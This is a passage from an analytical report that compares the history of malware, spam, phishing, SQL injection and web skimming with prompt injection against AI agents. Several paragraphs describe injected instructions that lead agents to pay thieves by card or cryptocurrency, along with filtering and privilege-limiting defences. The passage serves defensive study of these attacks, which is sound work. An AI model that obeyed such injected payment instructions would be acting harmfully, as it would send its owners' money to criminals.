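Ransomware payments hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, going by the first estimate for each year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis first estimated $813 million for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis later raised the 2024 total to $892 million as it discovered more payments, which leaves the 2025 figure 8 per cent lower. It expects the 2025 total to rise to about $900 million in the same way.

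The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by half in the same year. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 63.8 per cent to 28.8 per cent. It had been 78.9 per cent in 2022. If both figures describe the same victims, the number of payments fell by about a third. The total amount paid fell by much less because payments became larger, with the median rising from $12,738 to $59,565. Someone who counted only attacks would have greatly overestimated how well the gangs did that year.

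Ransoms are also only part of the harm. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, three times what all victims paid in ransoms that year. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, separates direct losses from indirect costs and spending on defence. The distinction is useful for ransomware because a gang can do billions of dollars' worth of damage while earning very little.

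Official crime reports make ransomware look minor. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives total reported losses of more than $20 billion and almost 3,000 complaints a day. Only 3,611 of the complaints concerned ransomware, with losses of just over $32 million, according to SC Media's *Cyber-enabled fraud, ransomware losses spike, FBI reports*. That is about 0.3 per cent of complaints and less than 0.2 per cent of losses. Ransomware isn't among the FBI's ten costliest crimes, a list led by investment fraud at $8.6 billion. The ransoms that Chainalysis traced worldwide were about 25 times the FBI's figure. The two figures cover different territories, but many companies probably don't tell the FBI about attacks or what they cost.

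Breaking into a company's network remains cheap. Criminals who specialise in selling such access received about $14 million in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, and gangs collected about $59 in ransoms for every traceable dollar that went to these sellers. The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. As with the stolen bank passwords in section 4, most of the value is in the ability to turn access into money.

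### Sabotage by states

The most destructive malware has a different origin. In a 2007 test, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large generator by sending commands to its controls. Three years later, researchers discovered Stuxnet, which had made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts believe the United States and Israel were responsible, though neither government has admitted it.

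Stuxnet also infected roughly 100,000 ordinary computers and did almost nothing to them, so it would have looked like a widespread but harmless worm in a table of infections. Studying hobbyists' viruses would not have helped predict it either. A better clue was that two capable governments badly wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme and had few other ways to do it short of bombing.

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but paying couldn't restore the files. The attackers hid the malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. The attackers made almost no money, but the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, more than ten times what ransomware gangs collected in 2025.

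States borrow from criminals. NotPetya was made to look like ransomware, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Chainalysis found criminals and state-linked groups now rent some of the same servers and networks. A large criminal market can therefore make state attacks cheaper or easier to disguise, but it doesn't give a state a reason to attack.

### A dispute over game servers

Mirai is the best malware example for people who think nuisances grow into serious attacks. Three young Americans involved in the business of running Minecraft servers wrote it in 2016. Players leave a server that keeps going down, so operators and the companies that protected them had a reason to knock rivals offline. Mirai took over cameras and home routers by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. The Morris worm had carried a similar list of 432 passwords in 1988.

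At its peak, Mirai controlled about 600,000 devices. Its creators then published the code, and in October 2016 somebody used a version of it to attack Dyn, a company that helped direct traffic to many large websites. Twitter, Netflix and others became hard to reach for hours. A person who later pleaded guilty over the attack had been trying to disrupt Sony's PlayStation network, and the damage to everyone else was a side effect.

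A quarrel among gamers led to serious harm within months, involving the same software and some of the same people. Mirai's creators also used their network for advertising fraud. Money was involved from the start, though, because a popular Minecraft server could earn a good income. Mirai shows how a small commercial dispute can escalate, which is a little different from a joke turning into a crime. It also shows that publishing a tool can matter more than its creators' intentions.

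### What the attack mix would have predicted

The dates below are approximate, because people can disagree about when a use became common or a harm serious.

| Kind of attack | First demonstration | Common nuisance use | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading programs | 1971, Creeper | From about 1987 | 1999–2000, Melissa and ILOVEYOU |
| Malware that steals passwords | By 1996 | About 2000, free internet access | 2006–2010, card markets and Zeus |
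| Hiring out infected computers | 2003, Sobig | 2003, spam | By 2010, installing Zeus and other malware |
| Ransomware | 1989, AIDS Trojan | No clear stage | 2013, CryptoLocker |
| Sabotage of machinery | 2007, Idaho test | None | By 2010, Stuxnet |
| Hijacked household devices | 2012, an anonymous researcher's survey of the internet | 2014–2016, attacks on game servers | 2016, Mirai |

The gap between demonstration and serious harm ranges from about 3 years to 29. It is shorter for more recent attacks, which may be because criminals and states now have more money, skill and ready-made tools. But the table would show shorter gaps for recent attacks even if nothing had changed, because an idea from 2012 that will take 25 years to cause serious harm isn't in it yet.

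An observer in 1990 would have seen jokes, warnings, some vandalism and one student's experiment that got out of control. The only attempt at extortion had earned nothing and ended in an arrest. The obvious forecast was more of the same, with occasional greater damage. That forecast would have held up well for about a decade, but it would have missed the rise of an industry based on theft. The wire fraud problem that GAO raised in 1989 shows that most people weren't thinking of viruses as a way to make money.

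By 2000, worm outbreaks had become much larger. GAO told Congress to expect attacks that were more sophisticated, more damaging and harder to detect. All three predictions came true, but they didn't cover attackers' motives. Extending the trend from Melissa to ILOVEYOU would have correctly predicted more conspicuous worms until about 2004. After that, criminals who wanted to keep using a computer had good reason to avoid being noticed by its owner.

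The observer in 2010 had much better data and still would have missed ransomware. Caballero and colleagues reproduce a list of the 20 malware families that the security company FireEye saw most often that spring. They include programs for stealing information, sending spam, selling fake antivirus software and faking clicks on advertisements. Zeus is third, and none of the 20 is ransomware. Caballero later wrote about the study and listed six ways malware made money, but ransomware wasn't one of them. A forecast based on this mix would have predicted more bank theft, which did follow, and almost no extortion, three years before CryptoLocker.

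Someone in 2010 could have made a better forecast by asking what extortionists still lacked. Encryption and infected computers were already available, but a good way to collect payment was not, which would have been a good reason to watch Bitcoin. The same reasoning could have misled an observer in 2006, when thieves were already paying one another in E-Gold but ransomware still failed to take off. US prosecutors charged E-Gold's operators in 2007, and it soon became less useful to criminals. An observer who checked for missing parts would have been right to expect ransomware in either year, but in 2006 would have expected it about seven years too early.

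## Compare with email and the web: from spam and defacement to fraud and data theft

Email and the web attract pranks and serious crimes at the same time, whereas with malware the two mostly belong to different decades. An accounts department may receive an advertisement for fake pills and a forged invoice for $1 million on the same morning. A single flaw in a website may let one intruder leave a joke on the home page and another copy the customers' card numbers. This overlap makes it easier to check whether the common attacks help predict the rare ones.

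### Spam began as advertising

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer company DEC, tried to email every Arpanet address on the US West Coast. His message advertised two presentations of a new computer and went to 393 people. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* calls it possibly the first spam ever. One recipient complained that it had shut down his system, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd*. The network's administrators reprimanded Thuerk, but CJR's *And that’s the way it was* (2013) reports that the message produced some sales.

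The next famous case came 16 years later, in April 1994. Two immigration lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, used Usenet, a collection of public discussion groups, to advertise their help with the US green card lottery. Their short program posted the advertisement to more than 5,500 groups in about 90 minutes, according to Today I Found Out's *The First Mass Commercial Internet Spam Campaign is Launched* (2012). They later claimed that the advertisement earned them $100,000.

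People already knew how to send spam during those 16 years but, as with ransomware, they lacked a way to make money from it. Thuerk's readers were a few hundred people on a government network, and they could complain to people with power over the sender. By 1994 the public was coming online and the old restrictions on commercial use were disappearing.

Both of these early senders were running a business and wanted customers, even though recipients experienced their messages as a nuisance. Spam therefore doesn't fit the story of pranksters who turned to crime. A religious message had also flooded Usenet in January 1994, but no industry grew out of it.

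### What 350 million emails earned

By 2008 spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion emails a day, but hardly anyone outside the business knew how often one led to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) joined a spammer's network to measure this, and reported the results in *Spamalytics*. They studied the campaign that Herley used as an example of a mass attack in section 4.

Storm was a network of infected computers. Most of them sent spam, and some relayed messages between the senders and the operators' own servers. Any infected machine that other computers could reach directly over the internet became a relay, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own and waited for the spam-sending computers to connect.

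1. An infected computer asked one of the researchers' machines for work. The operators' server replied with a template for an email, a list of addresses and a list of web links.
2. The researchers' software swapped the links for links to their own copy of the advertised online pharmacy.
3. The infected computer sent the emails as usual. Anyone who clicked arrived at the copy, which recorded the visit and what the visitor put in the shopping basket.
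4. When a visitor tried to pay, the copy displayed an error message and took no card details.

The researchers' machines sent no spam, and the recipients would have received the same emails anyway, with links to the real pharmacy. The researchers also diverted a second kind of Storm email, which invited people to download a program to view a postcard from a friend. They replaced the operators' program, which infected the computer, with a harmless one that only reported that somebody had run it.

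| Stage | Pharmacy emails | Postcard emails |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site, without automated visitors | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempts to buy, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The 28 "sales" were attempts to pay, and some of the cards might not have worked. The baskets came to $2,731.88, and all but one contained male-enhancement products. With so few sales, a campaign whose true average was anywhere from about 19 to 40 could plausibly have produced 28 by chance. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their rates in any other context. Herley's claim that a targeted attacker needs about 900,000 times a spammer's return rests on this one campaign, so the figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

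About one in 265,000 postcard emails led somebody to run the program, compared with one sale for every 12.4 million pharmacy emails. One in 12 visitors to the postcard site ran the program, while one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy. The more harmful email succeeded more often because people are much more willing to open a free file than to pay a stranger.

The experiment also shows that raw counts can mislead. Security companies and researchers run programs that follow the links in spam. These programs came from only a tenth of the internet addresses that reached the pharmacy site, but they made 87 per cent of the requests for its pages, so a count of requests would mostly have measured anti-spam work.

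Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5 per cent of the Storm botnet. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the pharmacy emails would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if they never stopped. That is substantial revenue, but far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM researcher had said Storm's spam was making.

The profit is even less certain. Spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million emails, so a customer would have paid more than $25,000 to send emails that took in $2,731.88, and the pharmacy would have kept about half of that. The campaign made financial sense only for a sender who didn't pay the market price. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, partly because the pharmacy and postcard emails went to almost the same mix of addresses. If so, the same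 people were sending petty advertisements and infecting computers in the same month, rather than graduating from one to the other.

A very low success rate is therefore no protection when attempts cost almost nothing. The models tested in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* followed 1.6 per cent of injections, about 200,000 times the rate at which Storm's emails produced sales. The two rates measure different things, since the models had no way to pay anyone. An injection on a web page also reaches only the agents that visit the page, whereas a spammer can choose 350 million addresses and could email injections to them directly.

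Efforts to stop spam also helped to finance worse crimes. When mail providers began to block the addresses of known spammers, spammers switched to sending through other people's infected computers, which helped create the trade described in section 5. During the experiment, 81 per cent of the infected machines that reported back appeared on a single widely used blocklist, so spammers needed a steady supply of new ones. Spammers responded to filters that looked for familiar wording by varying each message and sending even more of them. Web pranks have created no comparable demand, because pranksters have no income to spend on getting round filters.

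### Three banks

By 2010 few spammers sold anything themselves. They advertised online shops for a commission, usually 30 to 50 per cent of each sale, and the businesses behind the shops arranged the goods and the payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues investigated which part of this trade would be hardest to replace.

Researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and visited sites that accounted for 98 per cent of them. They kept the sites that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. They traced about 69,000 web domains to 45 businesses by comparing the text and code of the pages.

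They then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid card for each so that the card records would identify the bank that received the money. The banks authorised 76 of the payments and completed 56, and 49 of those orders arrived. The shops mostly delivered because a customer who receives nothing can ask the bank for a refund, and a shop with too many refunds would lose its account.

Only 13 banks handled the payments, and three of them served more than 95 per cent of the spam for these goods. A single bank in Azerbaijan accounted for over 60 per cent. To calculate these shares, the researchers assumed that each business used the same bank for all its sites, which was true in nearly every case they could check. The percentages measure spam, not sales, and the study left out pornography and gambling.

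Levchenko and colleagues found that most other parts of the business were cheap and easy to replace. A new domain cost a dollar or less in bulk, and a server that ignored complaints could cost as little as $30 a month. But a new account for accepting cards took days or weeks, because the bank and the card network had to approve it, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. Some of the businesses changed banks in the following months. But when owners of copied brands later made test purchases and had the card networks close the accounts, several of the businesses suffered badly.

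This is the third example, after stolen bank passwords and ransomware, in which collecting the money was harder than the attack. It also suggests checking how injected payment instructions collect the money. The $5,000 pages in section 1 send agents to an ordinary payment account, which the payment company can close. The pages that Zscaler found direct agents to pay in cryptocurrency, so the victim has no bank to complain to. The two instructions may be equally crude, but a thief is more likely to keep the cryptocurrency.

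### Phishing and forged invoices

In phishing, a criminal pretends to be a bank or another familiar company to get someone's password, card number or personal details. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and persuades an employee to send a payment to the wrong account. Often the criminal has first broken into a real mailbox and read enough to know which invoice is due.

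The FBI counts the two separately in its report for 2025. The losses per complaint below are the reported losses divided by the number of complaints.

| | Phishing and spoofing | Business email compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, 2025 | 191,561 | 24,768 |
| Reported losses, 2025 | $215.8 million | $3,046.6 million |
| Loss per complaint, 2025 | $1,127 | $123,005 |
| Loss per complaint, 2024 | $362 | $129,193 |
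| Loss per complaint, 2023 | $63 | $137,132 |

Phishing complaints outnumbered complaints about business email compromise by nearly eight to one, but the average loss from business email compromise was 109 times as large. Business email compromise made up 11 per cent of the combined complaints and 93 per cent of the combined losses. Most complaints in a random sample would describe small losses or none, so anyone judging by the typical complaint would seriously underestimate how much money criminals take by email.

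Part of this contrast arises because the FBI assigns each complaint only one type of crime. If a phishing email gives a criminal the password to a company mailbox, and a forged invoice follows, the whole loss may count as business email compromise. The phishing row then contains mainly the cases that led to nothing worse. The FBI also counts text messages and phone calls as phishing, so the channels don't match exactly. The averages in both columns include the heavy-tailed losses described in section 3, so few victims of business email compromise will have lost anything close to $123,005.

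Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints fell by 36 per cent while reported losses rose more than elevenfold. Anyone who followed only the number of complaints would have thought the problem was fading. The FBI doesn't explain the rise in losses, and a few very large losses or a change in how complaints were classified could account for much of it. Business email compromise was steadier, with complaints up 15 per cent and the average loss down 10 per cent. The trend in complaints about phishing, the more common crime, therefore didn't predict even the direction of the trend for business email compromise, the more costly one.

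Two cases in the FBI's report show how the money moves. In March 2025, an elderly person in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase received an email, seemingly from the company handling the sale, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI asked the bank to freeze the account and discovered that its owner was also a victim. Another scam had led the owner to act as a money mule, accepting money and sending $1 million of it on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The earlier freeze had made the receiving bank suspicious, and the city's bank was able to recall the payment.

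Most of the money lost to business email compromise goes by wire transfer, as CyberScoop notes, and banks can sometimes stop a transfer if the victim reports it quickly. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop transfers in 3,900 cases of fraud of all kinds and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 per cent, though it gets involved only when there is still some chance of stopping the money. Business email compromise remains profitable even when criminals lose money on that scale, because one success can pay for many failed attempts.

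Phishing is a better example than spam of abuse that started as mischief. In the mid-1990s teenagers posed as staff of the internet provider AOL and asked other customers for their passwords, often just to get online for free. Some also took card numbers. Within a decade criminals were sending forged bank emails on a huge scale. They were clearly using the same trick, but nobody has shown how many of the teenagers moved on to bank fraud.

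The origins of business email compromise are clearer. Investigators have traced much of it to West African groups that had earlier run advance-fee and romance scams. These groups moved from small victims to large ones, which had more money and sent it more routinely, but they had been committing fraud all along.

Business email compromise is probably the closest precedent for theft through an AI agent that can pay bills. It requires only a believable request to someone with the authority to pay, not malicious software. The criminal sends that request to one company and has good reason to keep it secret.

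### Defaced websites

For many years the best records of attacks on websites were archives of defaced pages. Volunteers at Attrition.org saved copies of these pages until 2001, when they gave up because they were sometimes receiving more than 100 in a day, over three times the total for 1995 and 1996 combined. Another archive, Zone-H, continued the work and recorded nearly 1.5 million defacements in 2010. Most reports came from the intruders, who filled in a form that asked for their reason, and the most common answer was that they had done it for fun.

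These totals are useful for studying people who want an audience, but they include almost no thefts, because a thief who has copied a customer database won't report it to a public archive. Even a rise in defacements is hard to interpret, since it might come from more vandals, the same vandals with better tools, or competition for the top of Zone-H's rankings.

Archives of defaced websites contain good evidence about how secure those sites were. Someone who replaces a home page has found a way in that other people could have used for something worse. Petty prompt injections can be useful in the same way. If an agent obeys a hidden request for a poem, its owner learns that it might also obey a thief's instruction, although this reveals nothing about what thieves intend.

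Some defacers were protesters, and most defacers seem to have lost interest and stopped. A few became criminals, but the share is hard to estimate because most defacers used nicknames. Stealing card data from websites involved different skills and, above all, buyers for the cards.

### SQL injection

Many websites insert whatever a visitor types, such as a name, into a database command written in the language SQL. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can add instructions to the command, and the database will run them.

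Jeff Forristal, a security researcher who wrote as Rain Forest Puppy, described SQL injection in the online hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. Attackers used it both to deface sites and to steal data. In 2004 an intruder used it against CardSystems, a card payment processor, in a breach that exposed about 40 million card accounts.

The theft at Heartland Payment Systems was larger. Around the end of 2007 a gang used SQL injection to get into the company's corporate network through its website. The card data travelled on a separate network, and the intruders spent months finding a way into it. During 2008 they installed a program there that copied card details as payments passed through. Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. US prosecutors said the gang had taken more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and several other companies.

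SQL injection was only the first step at Heartland. The gang also needed patience, custom malware and a market for stolen cards like the one Franklin and colleagues recorded in 2006. Someone who had studied defacements in 1999 would have known about SQL injection but had no reason to expect the rest. The break-in came about nine years after the magazine article, and the theft at CardSystems about six years after it.

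The gang's leader, Albert Gonzalez, reportedly broke into NASA's computers at 14, later helped run a forum for trading stolen cards, and kept stealing while he was a paid informant for the US Secret Service. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2010. His career shows that a hobbyist can go from showing off to serious theft. To estimate how often this happens, one would also need to know how many teenagers broke into something and then got an ordinary job.

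SQL injection peaked around 2010, according to David C, and is now rare in websites, but it is still dangerous. In May 2023 a ransomware gang found an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a program many companies use to transfer files. The gang used it to steal data about tens of millions of people from more than 2,000 organisations, which did more damage than many thousands of defacements.

### Samy and the card skimmers

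In cross-site scripting, an attacker puts program code in text that a website displays, such as a comment or profile. When someone opens the page, their browser runs the code as if it belonged to the site.

In October 2005 Samy Kamkar, then 19, put such code in his profile on the social network MySpace. The code made anyone who viewed the profile send him a friend request, and added the words "but most of all, samy is my hero" to their own profile, along with a copy of itself. Within about 20 hours it had spread to more than a million profiles, and MySpace had to go offline to remove it. The flaw it used was seriously dangerous, because the code could also have taken private messages or posted anything in its victims' names, but it stole nothing, so the attack was a nuisance by the definition in section 1.

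A decade later, criminals were planting code in the payment pages of online shops. This is called web skimming, after the skimmers that thieves attach to cash machines. In 2018 attackers added 22 lines of code to British Airways' website to send customers' card details to their own server. The breach affected more than 400,000 people, and the UK's data protection regulator fined the airline £20 million. Customers would have noticed nothing, because their payments went through normally.

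The British Airways attackers got in with a stolen login belonging to a supplier's employee, not through cross-site scripting, and then altered a file on the airline's website. The theft still relied on the same weakness as Kamkar's joke, which is that a browser runs whatever code a trusted site sends. Criminals did use cross-site scripting in attacks on Japanese shops that came to light in 2021. They placed orders with code in fields such as the delivery address. When the shop's staff opened the order, the code ran in their browser and gave the criminals a way to install a skimmer.

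Different people were responsible for the joke and the thefts. Kamkar pleaded guilty in 2007, served probation and became a security researcher. The skimmers were card thieves who had earlier stolen numbers from tills, cash machines and payment companies. Chip cards had made copied cards less useful in physical shops, which probably made card details typed into a website, including the security code, more valuable. An observer of MySpace in 2005 could have learned that a planted script can reach a million people in a day, but would have had to look at the market for stolen cards to predict skimming.

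### How far the likeness to prompt injection goes

Security specialists have often compared prompt injection with SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that it might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C, writing for the NCSC, now considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages people to expect the same fix.

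The two attacks are alike in that a program combines its owner's commands with a stranger's text, and the stranger writes something that works as a command. The damage in both depends on what the program has permission to do. Cross-site scripting is an even closer match for indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the text and waits for somebody else's software to read it. The order forms in the Japanese shops worked much like an invoice that contains malicious instructions for an AI agent.

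The main difference is that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which reliably keeps a database's commands separate from a visitor's text (see section 1). Websites defend against cross-site scripting in a similar way, by converting the special characters in a visitor's text so that the browser displays the text instead of running it as code.

But a cure doesn't help until people use it. Programmers could already write parameterised queries when Forristal's article came out, yet SQL injection kept growing for more than ten years. David C says that few sites had dealt with the risk by the time SQL had become a core part of the web, and that defaults improved only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build AI into most of their software. The lack of a cure for prompt injection is a reason to expect such a wave to last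 longer. It is weaker evidence about when the wave would begin, which depends more on how many agents can do something valuable.

Spam may be a better guide to what happens if prompt injection has no complete fix. No mail provider can define spam precisely enough to block all of it and nothing else, so filters work by probability, as the defences against prompt injection do. These filters can still be very good. In Kanich and colleagues' test accounts, about seven in every 100,000 of the pharmacy emails reached the inbox on Gmail, and none did on Hotmail. A forged invoice is harder to filter because it goes to one company and may look like any other invoice.

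If filters for AI agents develop in the same way, they will catch the copied templates that dominate the counts in section 2 long before they catch an instruction written for one company. Minor attacks would stop working while serious ones could still succeed. Researchers scanning the web would see little change, because pranksters can leave an instruction on a page for years after it stops working.

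David C recommends limiting what an agent can do when a filter fails. He repeats a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from a stranger, its privileges should drop to those of the stranger. An agent that followed this rule could read an emailed invoice but couldn't pay it without someone else's approval. He also recommends that companies log an agent's failed attempts to use its tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an instruction right. Those logs could reveal preparations for a serious attack that a search of public web pages would miss.

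## Include the threats that stayed minor or came late

Every kind of malware in section 5's table ended in serious harm, and so did most of the email and web attacks in section 6, but people mostly write histories of the attacks that did damage. A list of those attacks can show how long the harm took to arrive, but not how often a nuisance leads to anything worse, because it leaves out the nuisances that didn't. To estimate that frequency, a forecaster needs a better reference class, meaning the set of past cases used to set a starting probability.

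Political scientists call this mistake selection on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by their outcome. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example. Scholars had studied fast-growing countries, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers and unions, so many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (severe repression) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth in East Asia but only 7 per cent across the developing world, where the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often, but the earlier studies had left them out.

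The belief that pranks lead to crimes could be wrong in the same way. Testing it requires looking at threats where pranks occurred, often alongside alarming forecasts, but crimes followed much later or not at all.

### The electronic Pearl Harbor

In 1991 the security analyst Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack on the country through its computers. Ronald Gove, of the security contractor SAIC, said in 1995 that the country faced one, and that doing a lot of damage took only a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience, according to Elon University's database of old predictions. In January 1997 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, repeated the warning and recommended spending $3 billion over five years, according to Government Executive (1997). The hacker group L0pht told the US Senate in 1998 that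 a small, skilled team with enough resources could shut down communications and utilities. *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't* (Lawson and Valeriano, 2020) quotes a 2012 warning by Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, of an attack that would "paralyze and shock the nation".

These warnings had plenty of small attacks to support them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* describes a hacker who practically shut down a New York internet provider for a week in 1996, and another, in Sweden, who jammed Miami's emergency phone lines in 1997 and was fined the equivalent of $345. In 1994 two young Britons broke into an Air Force laboratory's computers. When one of them copied data from a space centre to a machine in Latvia, investigators feared that someone in Eastern Europe was after secrets. Issues in Science and Technology's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, a sceptical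 article from 1998, recounts the case and calls the pair "petty nuisances".

The same article explains the origin of the famous figure of 250,000 break-ins to Pentagon computers in 1995. Officials had about 500 reports and assumed that only 0.2 per cent of break-ins led to a report, so they divided 500 by 0.002. This is the correction for hidden attacks from section 3, with a guess as the detection rate. A guess of 2 per cent would have given 25,000. The scientist who had led the investigation of the Air Force case called the figure bogus, partly because the reports included users' mistakes and harmless queries, and officials counted each of those as 500 break-ins when they scaled up.

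The Pentagon said it had stronger evidence. In a 1997 exercise, about 35 people playing the attackers supposedly proved that they knew how to take down the country's power system. But the Pentagon kept the details secret, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

In 2020 the think tank CSIS wrote in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* that there had never been a catastrophic cyberattack, meaning one that caused casualties and destruction on a large scale. That was still true in November 2026, when a run of unexplained outages led Newsweek to ask experts what a "cyber 9/11" might look like. In Skinner (2026), *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, one expert said that AI tools had brought such an attack a lot closer by enabling more people to find and exploit flaws. This forecast concerns attackers who use AI, not attacks on AI agents, and officials have made similar forecasts since the 1990s.

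Smaller harms did occur. CSIS also wrote that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack, which is no longer true. A ransomware gang attacked a London pathology contractor in June 2024, and health officials later confirmed that the disruption contributed to a patient's death, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025).

CSIS gives three reasons why the catastrophe hadn't happened. Most states and all non-state groups lacked the skill, despite yearly predictions for over a decade that such groups would acquire it within two or three years. Skilled criminals had almost nothing to gain from a blackout. States that could cause one expected massive retaliation. Terrorists also had an easier alternative. *Issues in Science and Technology* points out that a saboteur would need an insider's knowledge of the system, and an insider can smash the server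 with a hammer.

The record doesn't show whether weak ability or weak motive held terrorists back, but events in 2026 provide more evidence about Iran. CSIS had written that Iran might become able to do major damage through cyberattacks but would attempt it only once it had decided on a major armed conflict with the United States. In July 2026, with the two countries at war, hackers attacked the control technology of more than 30 Minnesota water systems (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). In the town of Braham, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). Investigators' preliminary view was that Iran was probably responsible (Washington Examiner, *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems*, 2026). By early August, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents,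 and the federal government had not confirmed that Iran was behind the Minnesota attacks (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026).

Hackers with suspected links to Iran also shut a small British power plant for four days, though officials said the wider grid was never in danger, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (2026). These attacks were serious but far from a Pearl Harbor. Experts had warned for three decades that such systems were weak, but the war was new. If Iran was responsible, the motive the war gave it explains the timing better than any trend in hacking.

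The early alarm also had downsides. Center for Inquiry (2006) argues that fear of an electronic Pearl Harbor led a new federal centre to spend extra counter-terrorism money on FBI agents who investigated hackers. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a study of 25 years of these warnings, found that they came mainly from government officials, often without evidence or a clear idea of who would attack. It notes a common complaint that the fixation on physical destruction left the United States watching for the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 election.

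### Phone worms after Cabir

Cabir, the first worm to spread from phone to phone, appeared in June 2004. It displayed the word "Caribe", looked for other phones over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and sent a copy of itself to the first one it found. Virus Bulletin's *Virus calling* (2004) reported that it carried no malicious payload, and its worst effect was to drain the battery.

Mikko Hypponen, chief research officer of the security company F-Secure, wrote in *Malware Goes Mobile* (2006) that phone malware was "little more than a nuisance today" but could quickly become a more formidable problem than PC malware unless the industry acted. For phones, he wrote, "the time is now 1988", when many experts had dismissed computer viruses as novelties. The number of malicious programs for smartphones had grown from one to more than 200 in two years, about as fast as PC viruses multiplied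 after Brain appeared in 1986. A version of Cabir spread so fast through the crowd at the 2005 world athletics championships in Helsinki that the stadium put a warning on its big screen.

McAfee expected 726 malicious phone programs by the end of 2006, up from 226 a year earlier. In an article published that November, Hypponen put the total at just over 300. McAfee and Hypponen may have counted differently, but growth probably fell well short of the forecast.

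Waves of phone worms never came. An article on the security site Vulners says attackers soon learned that worms made little money, and that stealing data and intercepting communications paid better. Bluetooth was also a poor way to spread, since it reached only about 10 metres and the victim had to accept the file. CommWarrior, a worm from 2005, repeated the request until the victim gave in. Kaspersky's *Five stories about Cabir, the first malware for smartphones* calls the Bluetooth method original but short-lived.

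Newer phones also closed off some of the routes. In a 2007 presentation for F-Secure, Hypponen put the chance of an iPhone virus at 90 per cent and listed the phone's closed design and lack of Bluetooth file transfers as obstacles. The forecast came true within three years, but the worm, called Ikee, was a prank. It infected only phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions and left a standard password in place, and it changed the background to a picture of the singer Rick Astley, according to Trend Micro's *Mobile Malware*.

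Hypponen's prediction of worms failed, but his prediction of crime on phones was correct. He pointed out that phones, unlike computers, have a built-in billing system, and predicted that criminals would exploit it. One program, RedBrowser, was already sending text messages to a Russian number at about $5 each. According to Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), money-making malware was increasing on phones by 2010, and phone malware had broadly followed the path of PC malware, but much faster.

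The warnings may have helped to prevent the worms. Hypponen had asked phone operators to filter infected messages and manufacturers to build in more protection, and any success would have made the forecast look wrong. But attackers had no obvious way to earn money from worms like Cabir, even on unprotected phones, and that is probably the better explanation.

### The long lull in Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. According to *Visual Basic Rises Again as a Document Malware Scripting Language* (Lemos, 2014), a macro virus called Concept began to spread through Microsoft Word documents in July 1995, and such viruses dominated malicious software for about six years before fading. One of them was Melissa, the email worm from section 5.

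The mistaken forecast about macro viruses was that the danger had passed. Grooten (2014), in *Macro malware on the rise again*, recalls that by about 2007 they were something "we didn't have to worry about any longer". A researcher later complained to him that young analysts no longer knew how to dissect one.

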